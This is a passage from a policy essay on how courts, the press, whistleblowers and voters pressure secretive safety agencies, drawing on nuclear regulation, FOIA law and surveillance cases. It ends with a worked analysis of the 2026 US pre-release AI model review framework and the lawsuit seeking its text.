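Few citizens can check a zero-knowledge proof, so using one may seem only to replace trust in officials with trust in mathematicians. A similar concern led Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to rule in 2009 against the voting machines used in the 2005 federal election. It held that ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge.

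That standard suits elections, which have to convince the losers, and a country can always go back to counting paper ballots. It would be too strict for a safety agency, because most people cannot follow a reactor safety analysis or a virology experiment either. It matters more who can check the evidence. Under ordinary secrecy, only people the government has cleared can examine it, whereas anyone with the skill can test a public proof, including foreign experts, rival developers and the agency's opponents, and anyone who finds an error can show it to everyone else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith". Most people would still have to trust experts to check a public proof, but they could at least rely on experts who disagree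 with one another.

This argument works only if such people exist and do the checking. An agency should publish its checking software and could pay outsiders who find faults in it. The software is more likely to be faulty than the mathematics. Solberg notes that a computer has verified the mathematical argument that FlashProve's method is sound, but the developers have only tested the programs that carry it out.

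Some proof systems, including the one Frankle and colleagues timed, also depend on secret random numbers chosen once, at the start. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Several institutions can reduce this risk by generating the numbers jointly, so that a forger would need all of them to cheat. Voters who do not understand the calculation can still see whether the participants include the opposition party and a hostile newspaper or are all offices of the same ministry.

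The agency can also make part of the process easy to follow by drawing the audit sample in public, as lotteries do, and stating in plain words what each proof established. For example, most people can understand "We graded all 400 answers by rules that we sealed on 3 March", and experts can check it. No proof can support the claim "Cryptographically verified as safe".

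## When the press, the courts and protesters intervene

An agency can have honest inspectors, a committee with security clearances and sealed test files and still refuse to admit a mistake. Outsiders who want to force it to act need evidence of what it is hiding and leverage over it, such as a court order, an election, or the ability to withhold help the agency needs.

### The withheld accident study

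In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, estimated that a reactor accident could at worst cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. Opponents of nuclear power often quoted the study, known as WASH-740. In 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for an update. The new results were worse because reactors had become larger and contained more radioactive material.

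*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the AEC tried to offset these results by showing that such accidents were very unlikely. One contractor could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which could mean up to two a year with 1,000 reactors running. Another method gave odds so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had only one accident. The regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

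Opponents knew the update existed, so they could keep asking for it. The AEC refused both them and Senator Mike Gravel, though it promised Gravel a new study. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue, and the AEC's leaders decided they had to release the update. The campaign group WISE International instead credits a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) by the Union of Concerned Scientists. Both accounts may be right, since Cherry represented a coalition that the Union advised. In the update's worst case, about 45,000 people would die.

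By then the AEC had hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, to estimate the probability of accidents. Its general manager hoped that the new study would "bury" WASH-740. In his draft of August 1974, Rasmussen predicted milder consequences than WASH-740 had, but he put the yearly chance of a serious accident at about one in 17,000 per reactor, whereas regulators had long assumed one in a million. He traced much of the risk to small leaks and human error, which together caused the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Outside pressure had pushed the AEC into the study, which it wanted for public relations, but its own experts learned from the results.

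### The emergency cooling hearings

If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system is supposed to flood the core before it melts. In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC researchers in Idaho tested such a system on a model core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail, but they cast doubt on the computer programs that the AEC used to predict what would happen in such an accident. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000), the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it while it worked on a response.

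In June 1971 the AEC issued interim safety rules for emergency cooling. The Union of Concerned Scientists had meanwhile heard about the tests from a Chicago citizens' group. The Union described them at a press conference in July, and two national television networks reported the story that evening. Much of the account that follows comes from *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter sympathetic to the challengers that was written before the AEC's break-up and posted online in 2019.

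Citizens could contest the licence for an individual plant at a local hearing, where they had the right to subpoena witnesses and documents. Dan Ford, a young economist working with the Union, questioned witnesses at the hearing on the Indian Point 2 reactor near New York. In December 1971 the hearing's board told the AEC that it had serious questions about the interim rules. To avoid repeating the argument at every plant, the AEC called a single national hearing. It refused the challengers subpoenas and appointed a board of its own employees, according to Ford and Kendall (1974). A coalition of sixty citizens' groups took part.

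The hearing opened in January 1972. When the coalition threatened a FOIA lawsuit, the AEC released most of the internal memos the group had demanded. In one memo, written weeks before the interim rules came out, AEC specialists Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar warned that the cooling system's performance "cannot be defined with sufficient assurance to provide a clear basis for licensing". More documents arrived in unmarked envelopes. An AEC lawyer accidentally gave Ford a list of hints for witnesses, which included "Never disagree with established policy."

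The challengers used the memos to work out what to ask. Cherry asked the task force that had written the rules whether any member could not personally support its testimony, and Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. The chairman disagreed with Lauben but admitted, when Cherry asked, that Lauben understood that part of the problem better. P. L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, had submitted bland written testimony, but under questioning he sharply criticized the rules and read out the names of 28 colleagues who he said shared his concerns. Curtis Haire, who managed the Idaho laboratory's safety programme, testified that AEC headquarters had made his staff cut almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors.

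Henry Kendall, the physicist who did the coalition's technical analysis, said that the AEC's experts knew more about emergency cooling than he did but "are not heard". The challengers' main contribution was a public setting where someone could ask the experts direct questions. Answering hurt some of their careers. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post as the hearing began, and Haire later lost his position, though officials denied that this was retaliation.

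The national hearing lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. By moving the argument there, the AEC removed it from the local hearings, where the challengers could have delayed a licence. In the autumn of 1972, while the national hearing was still under way, the AEC told its local boards to disregard the cooling question and go ahead with licensing 17 plants. In December 1973 it adopted rules slightly stricter than the interim ones. Walker calls the revisions small but important, while Kendall had dismissed the staff's proposal for them as largely "cosmetic".

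### How far the hearings broke up the commission

In May 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took reactor safety research away from the division that had cut the Idaho reports. In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that split the AEC. The NRC and a separate energy research agency opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

The hearings were only one cause. The AEC had also lost public confidence over radiation limits, hot water discharged into lakes and rivers, and a failed plan to bury nuclear waste in Kansas. Walker notes that people had proposed separating promotion from regulation since the 1950s, and that the idea became urgent only after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, when President Nixon wanted an agency that would license plants faster. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*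 (1974), put energy research first and called the separation an "additional purpose" that answered "growing criticism".

The hearings probably had more influence on the new regulator's design. They had shown that the people promoting reactors could decide which safety experiments regulators got. The original bill would have left the new regulator dependent on the energy research agency and outside contractors for safety research. The committee gave it its own research office to end that control.

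### Freedom of information lawsuits

The coalition got its memos by threatening to use the Freedom of Information Act, which was then only a few years old. An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a request. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. If it misses the deadline, the requester can usually sue at once. To withhold a record, the agency must show that one of nine exemptions applies, and it must still release any parts it can reasonably separate from the exempt ones. Five of the exemptions matter most to a safety agency.

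| Exemption | What it covers | What a requester can argue |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Properly classified information | The agency ignored the classification rules, or has already disclosed the information officially |
| **3** | Information that another statute protects | That statute does not cover this record |
| **4** | Trade secrets and confidential business information | The company does not in fact keep the information private |
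| **5** | Internal advice and legal discussions | The agency adopted the advice as its policy, or the document only states facts |
| **7** | Law enforcement records, if release would cause certain harms | The agency did not compile the record for law enforcement |

Since 2016 an agency has also had to foresee a specific harm from release, unless another law forbids disclosure.

Marking a document "Official Use Only" does not exempt it from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a resident of the Puget Sound area wanted maps showing how far an explosion at a nearby weapons depot might reach. The Navy relied on an exemption for internal personnel rules, which agencies had also used to withhold sensitive security information. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the exemption covered only personnel matters. In 2019, the Court held that companies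 need not show that disclosure would hurt them competitively to keep their information confidential, at least if they keep it private and gave it to the government on a promise of secrecy. An AI developer that gets such a promise from a testing agency therefore has a strong defence against requests for its test results.

A requester who has not seen a document can hardly dispute an agency's reasons for withholding it. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court therefore required agencies to provide an index listing each withheld document or passage, the exemption claimed and the reason. A useful entry might read, "Page 4, paragraph 2: describes an unrepaired fault in a laboratory's alarm; Exemption 7; release would help an intruder." An entry that reads only "Sensitive test information" is too vague for the requester to dispute.

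An agency can sometimes avoid providing even the index by refusing to confirm or deny that any records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship that the CIA used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. It may be justified if confirming that a record exists would reveal an investigation. But it turns a shallow secret back into something close to a deep one, so an agency that publicly tests every major AI model has little excuse for refusing to confirm that it has test reports.

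Judges can read disputed documents in private, but they rarely overrule officials on security. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not question whether a document was properly classified. Representative Patsy Mink and other members of Congress had brought the case over an underground nuclear test in Alaska. Congress reversed the Court's rule the next year, overriding a presidential veto. Courts still give an agency's sworn explanation substantial weight, and often ask only whether it is logical or plausible. Judges have reason to be cautious, because they cannot take back a document once it is published, and few of them know what a foreign intelligence service could do with it.

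Deference matters most when officials use the mosaic argument, that harmless pieces can combine into a harmful whole. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and institutions involved in its old mind-control experiments, partly because a foreign service might piece together what the agency was doing. A judge cannot easily reject such a claim without knowing which other pieces an adversary has. Pozen warned in a 2005 article that officials can make the argument in a form nobody can disprove. A judge can at least require the agency to name those pieces privately. The same rules will apply to the lawsuit over the US framework for testing AI models.

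### The Snowden leaks

People cannot request records of a programme they have never heard of, and until 2013 they could not easily sue over one either. In February of that year the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their messages, since only the government knew whom it was monitoring.

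On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a court order that Edward Snowden had leaked. It required part of the phone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer, so it could now show that the government had collected its records, and it sued six days later. A judge dismissed the case that December, but in May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled the programme unlawful.

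The law let the government collect records "relevant" to an authorized investigation. Officials argued that everyone's records were relevant because some might prove useful later. The appeals court called this reading "unprecedented and unwarranted". It did not order the NSA to stop immediately, because the law was due to expire on 1 June and Congress was already debating what to do. On 2 June, a day after the law lapsed, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection that November. The act also required the government to publish the surveillance court's significant opinions, or at least summaries of them.

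The leak led to further disclosures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had been suing for records about the programme since 2011. After the leak, officials could no longer plausibly claim that the programme's existence was secret, and in September 2013 they released hundreds of pages, including the 2009 court records on the NSA's misuse of its alert list. The privacy board's report and the president's review then gave Congress evidence that did not depend on Snowden's word.

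The expiry date mattered as well as the leak, because it forced Congress to vote on the programme. Snowden copied far more than the phone-record order. The House intelligence committee said in 2016 that he took about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. Officials said surveillance targets had changed how they communicated. Most of the evidence of damage is classified, so the public cannot easily weigh it against the leak's benefits.

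### Protected whistleblowing

Whistleblowing laws give insiders a safer route than leaking. They usually protect insiders from dismissal or other retaliation if they report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain people. Congress added such a protection for nuclear workers in 1978, a few years after Rosen and Haire lost their positions. A worker punished for raising a safety concern can complain to the Labor Department and seek reinstatement.

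Secrecy makes it difficult for whistleblowers to choose whom to tell. American intelligence employees can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency should pass it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, though not what it said. Once members knew about it, they used their ordinary powers to demand it, and they received it about two weeks later.

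Federal employees outside the intelligence agencies can sometimes go to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government was about to cancel marshals' overnight missions, days after warning them of a hijacking plot. Members of Congress protested, and the missions went ahead. His agency later fired him for disclosing what its regulations called sensitive security information. Whistleblower law does not protect a disclosure if a statute specifically forbids it or the information is properly classified. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that a ban in an agency's own regulation does not remove the protection, so an agency cannot get around the law just by writing a rule.

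AI raises a different problem because much of what worries insiders breaks no law. In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of AI companies pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct. That spring, the news site Vox had exposed OpenAI exit agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI then dropped the agreements.

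California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even when the company has broken no law. They can report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on it. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on their response. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of the law. Neither law protects someone who simply gives a test result to a newspaper.

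In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool. In the United States, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide, including those who report dangers that break no existing law.

These laws mainly concern developers' staff. An AI testing agency needs its own procedure for testers who think managers have suppressed a result. The NRC lets employees file a formal "differing professional opinion". People who weren't involved in the original decision review it, and the NRC can publish the file if the employee agrees. A new agency could also require any unresolved dissent about a dangerous model to go to the inspector general and the cleared committee within a fixed time, even if managers think it has no merit.

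### Shoreham

Opponents of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island had leverage over the regulator without needing secret documents, because the regulator's own rules required their local government's help.

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) was building the Shoreham nuclear plant, about 55 miles from New York City, at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. A demonstration that year drew 15,000 people, and police arrested hundreds, according to News 12's *power of the people*. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to require an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles of a plant, and it expected state and local governments to cooperate. On 17 February 1983, the legislature of Suffolk County, where the plant stood, resolved that no local plan could protect residents and that it would not carry one out, according to testimony in NRC files.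 New York State also refused to take part.

The courts let Suffolk County refuse to help with emergency planning but did not let it obstruct others. In 1986 a federal judge struck down a county law that made it a crime to play the part of county officials in an emergency drill without the legislature's approval, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (1986) explains. The next year an appeals court held that federal law did not stop the county from refusing to plan, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of* (1987).

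By 1988 the NRC had changed its rules so that it could approve a company's own plan, on the assumption that local officials would do their best in a real emergency. The county's refusal had delayed Shoreham's operating licence, but the NRC granted it on 20 April 1989 (Lochbaum, 2012, *Fission Stories #74*).

The state finally closed Shoreham by using its power over LILCO's finances. The plant had cost more than $5 billion and brought the company close to bankruptcy, and a state commission set the prices it could charge. In 1987 the commission denied LILCO a rate increase. An industry lobbyist took this to mean that the company would get no increase if the plant opened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York Agrees to Scuttle Never-Used Nuclear Plant* (1988). In a tentative deal in May 1988, the state agreed to buy the plant for a dollar and let LILCO raise its rates by 5 per cent a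 year for at least three years. They reached a final agreement early in 1989, six weeks before the plant received its licence. Richard Kessel, a leading opponent, later told the Long Island Press that Shoreham would have operated commercially without the deal.

The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire supports this explanation. Part of its ten-mile zone lay in Massachusetts, whose governor also refused to help with evacuation plans. But New Hampshire cooperated, and Massachusetts did not control the owners' finances the way New York controlled LILCO's. The plant received its licence in 1990.

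Shoreham's opponents won by wearing down the plant's owner, LILCO, until it had more to gain from settling. They could win without being right about evacuation, and federal emergency officials eventually accepted LILCO's plan. Long Island's electricity customers then paid much of the cost of a plant that never supplied them with commercial power.

### The Dutch referendum

Voters can judge a secret agency's powers even if they cannot judge its operations. In 2017 five students in Amsterdam started a petition for a referendum on the new Dutch intelligence law, which let the services intercept internet traffic in bulk from cables. Critics called it the *sleepwet*, or dragnet law. The students needed 300,000 signatures and got them months before the vote on 21 March 2018. About 49.4 per cent of voters opposed the law, 46.5 per cent supported it, and the rest left the ballot blank. Turnout was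 51.5 per cent, above the 30 per cent needed for a valid referendum.

The result was advisory, but the government had to reconsider the law. In April it promised that the services would make their interception "as targeted as possible" and would assess foreign partners sooner, before sharing data with them. Ministers would also decide each year whether to keep intercepted data, up to the legal limit of three years. The law took effect on 1 May with its main powers intact. Parliament later wrote the targeting requirement into the statute.

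These concessions were modest, but a vote of this kind is close to the debate Thompson wanted, in which the public decides what officials may do in secret without seeing each operation. The vote also gave the Dutch oversight committees a clearer standard to enforce. Parliament abolished national advisory referendums that July, as the governing parties had agreed before the vote, so opponents of the next surveillance law could not use one.

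### Protests about AI

No protest in 2025 or 2026 clearly changed how a national AI testing body works. Many protests targeted AI companies instead. In June 2025 the campaign group PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of breaking a promise to be open about its safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter making a similar complaint. In September activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

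Opponents of data centres have had more success with local councils. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a proposed large data centre. Angry residents had packed public meetings to object to its water and electricity use and to non-disclosure agreements that kept them from learning which company would use the site. The developer then pursued the project outside the city.

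Tucson's residents had leverage because they could vote out the council and the developer wanted the city's water. People who worry about dangerous AI models have no such leverage over a testing agency, and they rarely know when one of its decisions has harmed them. In England in August 2020, the exam regulator replaced cancelled exams with a formula that lowered nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had recommended. Students could see the harm on their results slips and protested, and the government abandoned the formula within four days. If an agency wants to hear from people outside the industry, it should tell people when a failed model has affected them.

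### What outside pressure costs

Some leaks cause serious harm. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that apparently came from the NSA. One of them exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before, but many organizations had not installed the update. In May criminals or state hackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment. It disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts. The equivalent for an AI testing agency would be a leak of the exact prompts that make a model give weapons advice.

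Outside pressure can also draw a regulator's attention to the danger that is in the news. The cooling hearings dealt mainly with a sudden break in a large pipe, which regulators considered the most likely way for a reactor to lose its water. But at Three Mile Island, a small valve stuck open and the operators misread the signs. Rasmussen's study had pointed to that kind of accident, but the NRC gave it much more attention only after the accident. The hearings may not have caused the neglect, since engineers had concentrated on large breaks for years. Still, a regulator that spends 135 days defending its rules on one kind of accident has less time to look for others.

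Officials may respond to exposure by writing less down. Haire testified that AEC headquarters had cut the Idaho reports because it did not want to spend time answering public questions about nuclear safety. Officials who expect every memo to reach a newspaper may settle their disagreements by phone, which leaves judges and inspectors general unable to find out who objected. A legislature can discourage this by requiring the agency to record any dissents and the reasons for each important decision, and by treating a missing record as a violation in itself.

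### What to have ready before a disclosure

Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI testing agency cleared a model even though one of its testers had found that the model would help people make a pathogen. The agency will do better if it has already prepared for such a story.

| When | What the agency does | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Within hours** | Confirms which documents are genuine, and asks the newspaper to leave out any detail that would help an attacker | A named official who can release information without waiting for a committee |
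| **The same day** | Briefs its cleared overseers, and warns the developer and anyone else at risk | A contact list, including other developers whose models may have the same flaw |
| **Within two days** | Publishes the rule it applied, the result and any dissents | Test reports that already keep dangerous details in a separate annex |
| **Within a week** | Lists what it is still withholding, with a reason for each item | An index that staff update whenever they withhold something |
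| **Within a month** | Lets the inspector general publish an account of what went wrong, including who raised the concern earlier and what managers did | A register of staff dissents that managers cannot edit |
| **Within six months** | Replaces any emergency rule with a considered one, or lets it lapse | A law that gives emergency rules an expiry date |

The agency should not deny a true story to protect a secret, because people will then have very little reason to believe its next denial. If it cannot safely confirm something, it can say so and tell its overseers why.

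The agency should also separate the search for the leaker from the inquiry into the tester's claim, and assign them to people who report to different managers. The model may be dangerous even if the leaker may have broken the law. The agency should first decide whether to restrict the model, since that decision cannot wait for the leak investigation.

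## A worked case: secret testing of AI models in the United States in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government began to review some AI models before their developers released them. It wrote rules for the reviews, showed them to several AI companies and kept them from the public. A nonprofit sued to see the rules, and in October the government refused to release a single page. Within five months, officials had to make most of the choices about secrecy that a safety agency faces, and they seem to have made several by default.

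### From the June order to the first restrictions

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process for determining which models count as "covered frontier models", and to set up a voluntary framework with AI developers for reviewing those models. Participating developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before providing it to anyone else. "Trusted partners" would then get the model before the general public.

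The partners were supposed to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps whoever has it first. If a power company gets it a few weeks before criminals do, the company can look for flaws in its own systems and fix them.

The administration took care to present the order as mild. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the 30-day review replaced a planned 90-day one, and the order expressly does not authorize a mandatory licence for new models. The White House said in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models, because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to the law firm King & Spalding.

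Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive. As a result, Anthropic suspended two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in the later lawsuit, states that BIS had never before used this power to control access to a model. Mythos 5 came back first for an undisclosed set of trusted partners, and BIS lifted the controls on 30 June. In late June OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted, at the government's request and without a public order.

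After that, developers could hardly treat the framework as optional. The Mondaq analysis had warned that companies might feel obliged to join, since refusing could hurt their reputation and draw national security scrutiny. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The label seems fair for the largest developers, though outsiders cannot tell whether any company has refused a review and released its model anyway.

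### A framework for invited readers

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. It was not classified, but the official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day several technology companies went to Washington to review the text, which Forlini (2026) described in Fortune as the current draft. An article carried by the AI Now Institute named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know the details.

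People briefed on the meetings soon described parts of the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models (those not released for download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Protect Democracy, summarizing press reports, adds that even the developer's employees would have restricted access to the model during the 30 days. The model would stay in a high-security environment that logs every access, and officials from several parts of the administration would share the review.

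These leaks leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the programme, including what happens if a model does badly, who makes the final decision, and whether a developer gets written reasons. The exclusion of open models may not last. A day after the Washington meeting, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding them.

The framework is close to secret law. Secret rules usually fail to change companies' behaviour, but the government showed this one to the companies it most wanted to influence, so it can work even though no one else knows what it says. A smaller company that trains a powerful model may not know whether the framework covers it. Customers and voters cannot tell whether officials applied the same rule to two rival developers.

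US law partly addresses this problem. Agencies have to publish general statements of policy, and they may not use an unpublished one against anyone who lacked actual notice of it. This rule would help a startup that nobody invited more than it would help OpenAI, and the public gets nothing from it unless someone sues for the policy's text.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the records on 7 August. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) covered the framework and GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House had announced on 14 July. GOLD EAGLE brings together AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and several agencies to find and fix software flaws. The White House did not disclose which companies had joined or on what terms.

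The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. In a sworn declaration, Protect Democracy (2026) reported that neither BIS nor the Treasury had acknowledged the requests. The White House science office said it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked the group to paste the text into its reply. None of this was unusual for a records request. But developers release new models every few weeks or months, so by the time the records arrive, the decision they concern may have passed.

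The group sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argued that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify" and that Congress could not oversee a programme whose terms it had not seen. Eight days later, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework, Semafor reported. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. The Next Web observed that these groups disagree about almost everything else in technology policy, which makes it harder to dismiss the letter as opposition to the administration or to AI.

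In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October ONCD answered for all four agencies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that ONCD declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which describes ONCD's letter and index, reports that the agencies found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page.

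| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"** | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and internal deliberation |
| **Draft executive order on AI security** | 7 | 24 May | 5 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| **28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners** | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential customer lists |

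The group had asked for GOLD EAGLE's terms, but the index describes no record of them. Either the agencies did not find the terms, or companies joined without written terms.

Despite the refusal, the index gives the framework's title, date and length, which makes the framework a shallower secret than before. The dates also show that officials were naming trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework that was supposed to govern the choice. The group has therefore learned that, for a time, the government was giving some organizations early access without a finished set of rules, which no official had announced.

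No court had ruled on the exemptions when Bot Mutiny described the index on 6 November. A judge could uphold some of them and reject others, because the three kinds of record in the lawsuit have little in common.

### The seven-page framework

The government's security argument is strongest for a few details that the framework may contain. A copy of an unreleased model sits in a secure environment for up to 30 days, and anyone who stole it could use it without the developer's safeguards. Describing where the copy is kept or how guards check access to it would help a thief. A precise threshold for dangerous abilities could show a foreign government what American testers can detect.

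Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted part of this argument. He told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

Protect Democracy mainly replies that the president made the same distinction himself. His order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" in one paragraph and a "voluntary framework" in the next, and describes only the first as classified. The group says in its complaint that it does not want the benchmarks or the thresholds. It also relies on the official's August statement that the framework is unclassified.

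This is good evidence of what the president intended, but it may not settle the legal question. Officials can still classify a document under the general classification rules when an order does not require them to. Those rules have allowed an agency to classify a document after someone requests it, provided a senior official takes part in the decision and the agency has not already made the information public. A judge would therefore want to know who classified the framework, when, and whether that person classified all seven pages or only some passages. If somebody classified the whole text after 7 August, the claim that every page could cause "grave damage to national security" would look much weaker.

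Showing the framework to companies does not automatically defeat the classification claim, since courts usually ask whether the government has disclosed the information to the public. It weakens the Exemption 5 claim more, because that exemption covers only documents that stay within or between agencies. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to papers that several Native American tribes had exchanged with the Interior Department, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests in a dispute over water. AI companies that review draft rules for their own products also have their own interests at stake.

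Exemption 5 also generally does not cover a finished policy. Officials have described the framework both as complete and as still evolving, and calling it still evolving makes it easier to withhold. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, argued that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the framework "do not have executive privilege". That seems right for a finished rule that officials use to decide when a company may release a product, but it is a little too broad, because an agency can sometimes withhold advice meant for the president.

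The government should publish most of the seven pages. It could remove the thresholds and the arrangements for storing models, mark each gap, and give the reason beside it. If the text keeps changing, the government can publish numbered, dated versions. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of any passage it withholds. The redaction would take an official perhaps a day or two.

### The draft order and the missing legal authority

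The government has a better legal case for withholding the draft executive order. The draft dates from nine days before the president signed the final version, and it includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The case for private deliberation is strong here because officials need to ask frankly whether a plan is legal. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington let the Justice Department withhold an opinion from the same office about the FBI's access to phone records, because the FBI had not adopted the opinion as policy.

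However, when Protect Democracy asked about the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the agencies identified only this privileged draft as a record of it. The public therefore has no official statement of that authority beyond the opening of the published order, which invokes the Constitution and "the laws of the United States of America" without naming a particular law.

The testing may not require a special statute. The government can normally ask a company for help without one, and a company can agree to let officials test its product. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) therefore overstates its case when it says that the process has no legal authority "of any kind". This holds only if the process is truly voluntary. If officials would use export controls against a developer that declined, they would need to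 show that export-control law allows this.

Withholding the draft does little harm if the government states its final legal position somewhere else. ONCD could publish a page that names the legal basis for the 30-day review and for requests to limit customers, and that states when the law allows BIS to issue a directive. The page would not reveal legal advice or anything about the tests. If lawyers cannot write it, the government may lack legal authority for some of these powers, which is a more serious problem than a records request.

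### The trusted partners

More than three-quarters of the withheld pages identify organizations that got early access to a covered model. Their names are more sensitive than the framework. With a list of trusted partners, hackers would know which companies to attack if they wanted to steal the model or the results of its search for flaws. Many partners are also the developer's customers, and a rival could use the list to approach them. ONCD says it withheld the names because they come from customer lists that the companies gave it in confidence.

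The names are also the part of the file that matters most for fair treatment. A bank that gets a powerful model early can fix its software while its competitor remains exposed and may not know why. Officials could favour companies that support the president, or refuse access to a critic. Protect Democracy raises this possibility and also asks whether any foreign government is on the list. It offers no evidence of favouritism, but the secrecy would hide any such evidence.

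The exemption for confidential business information covers information that the government obtained from a company, so it can protect the customer list. It fits less well with the government's own decision to approve one customer and reject another. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which ONCD cites, is an odder choice because it protects warnings about threats and descriptions of defences that companies share with the government. A customer's name is not obviously either, and a framework that the government wrote is even less like them.

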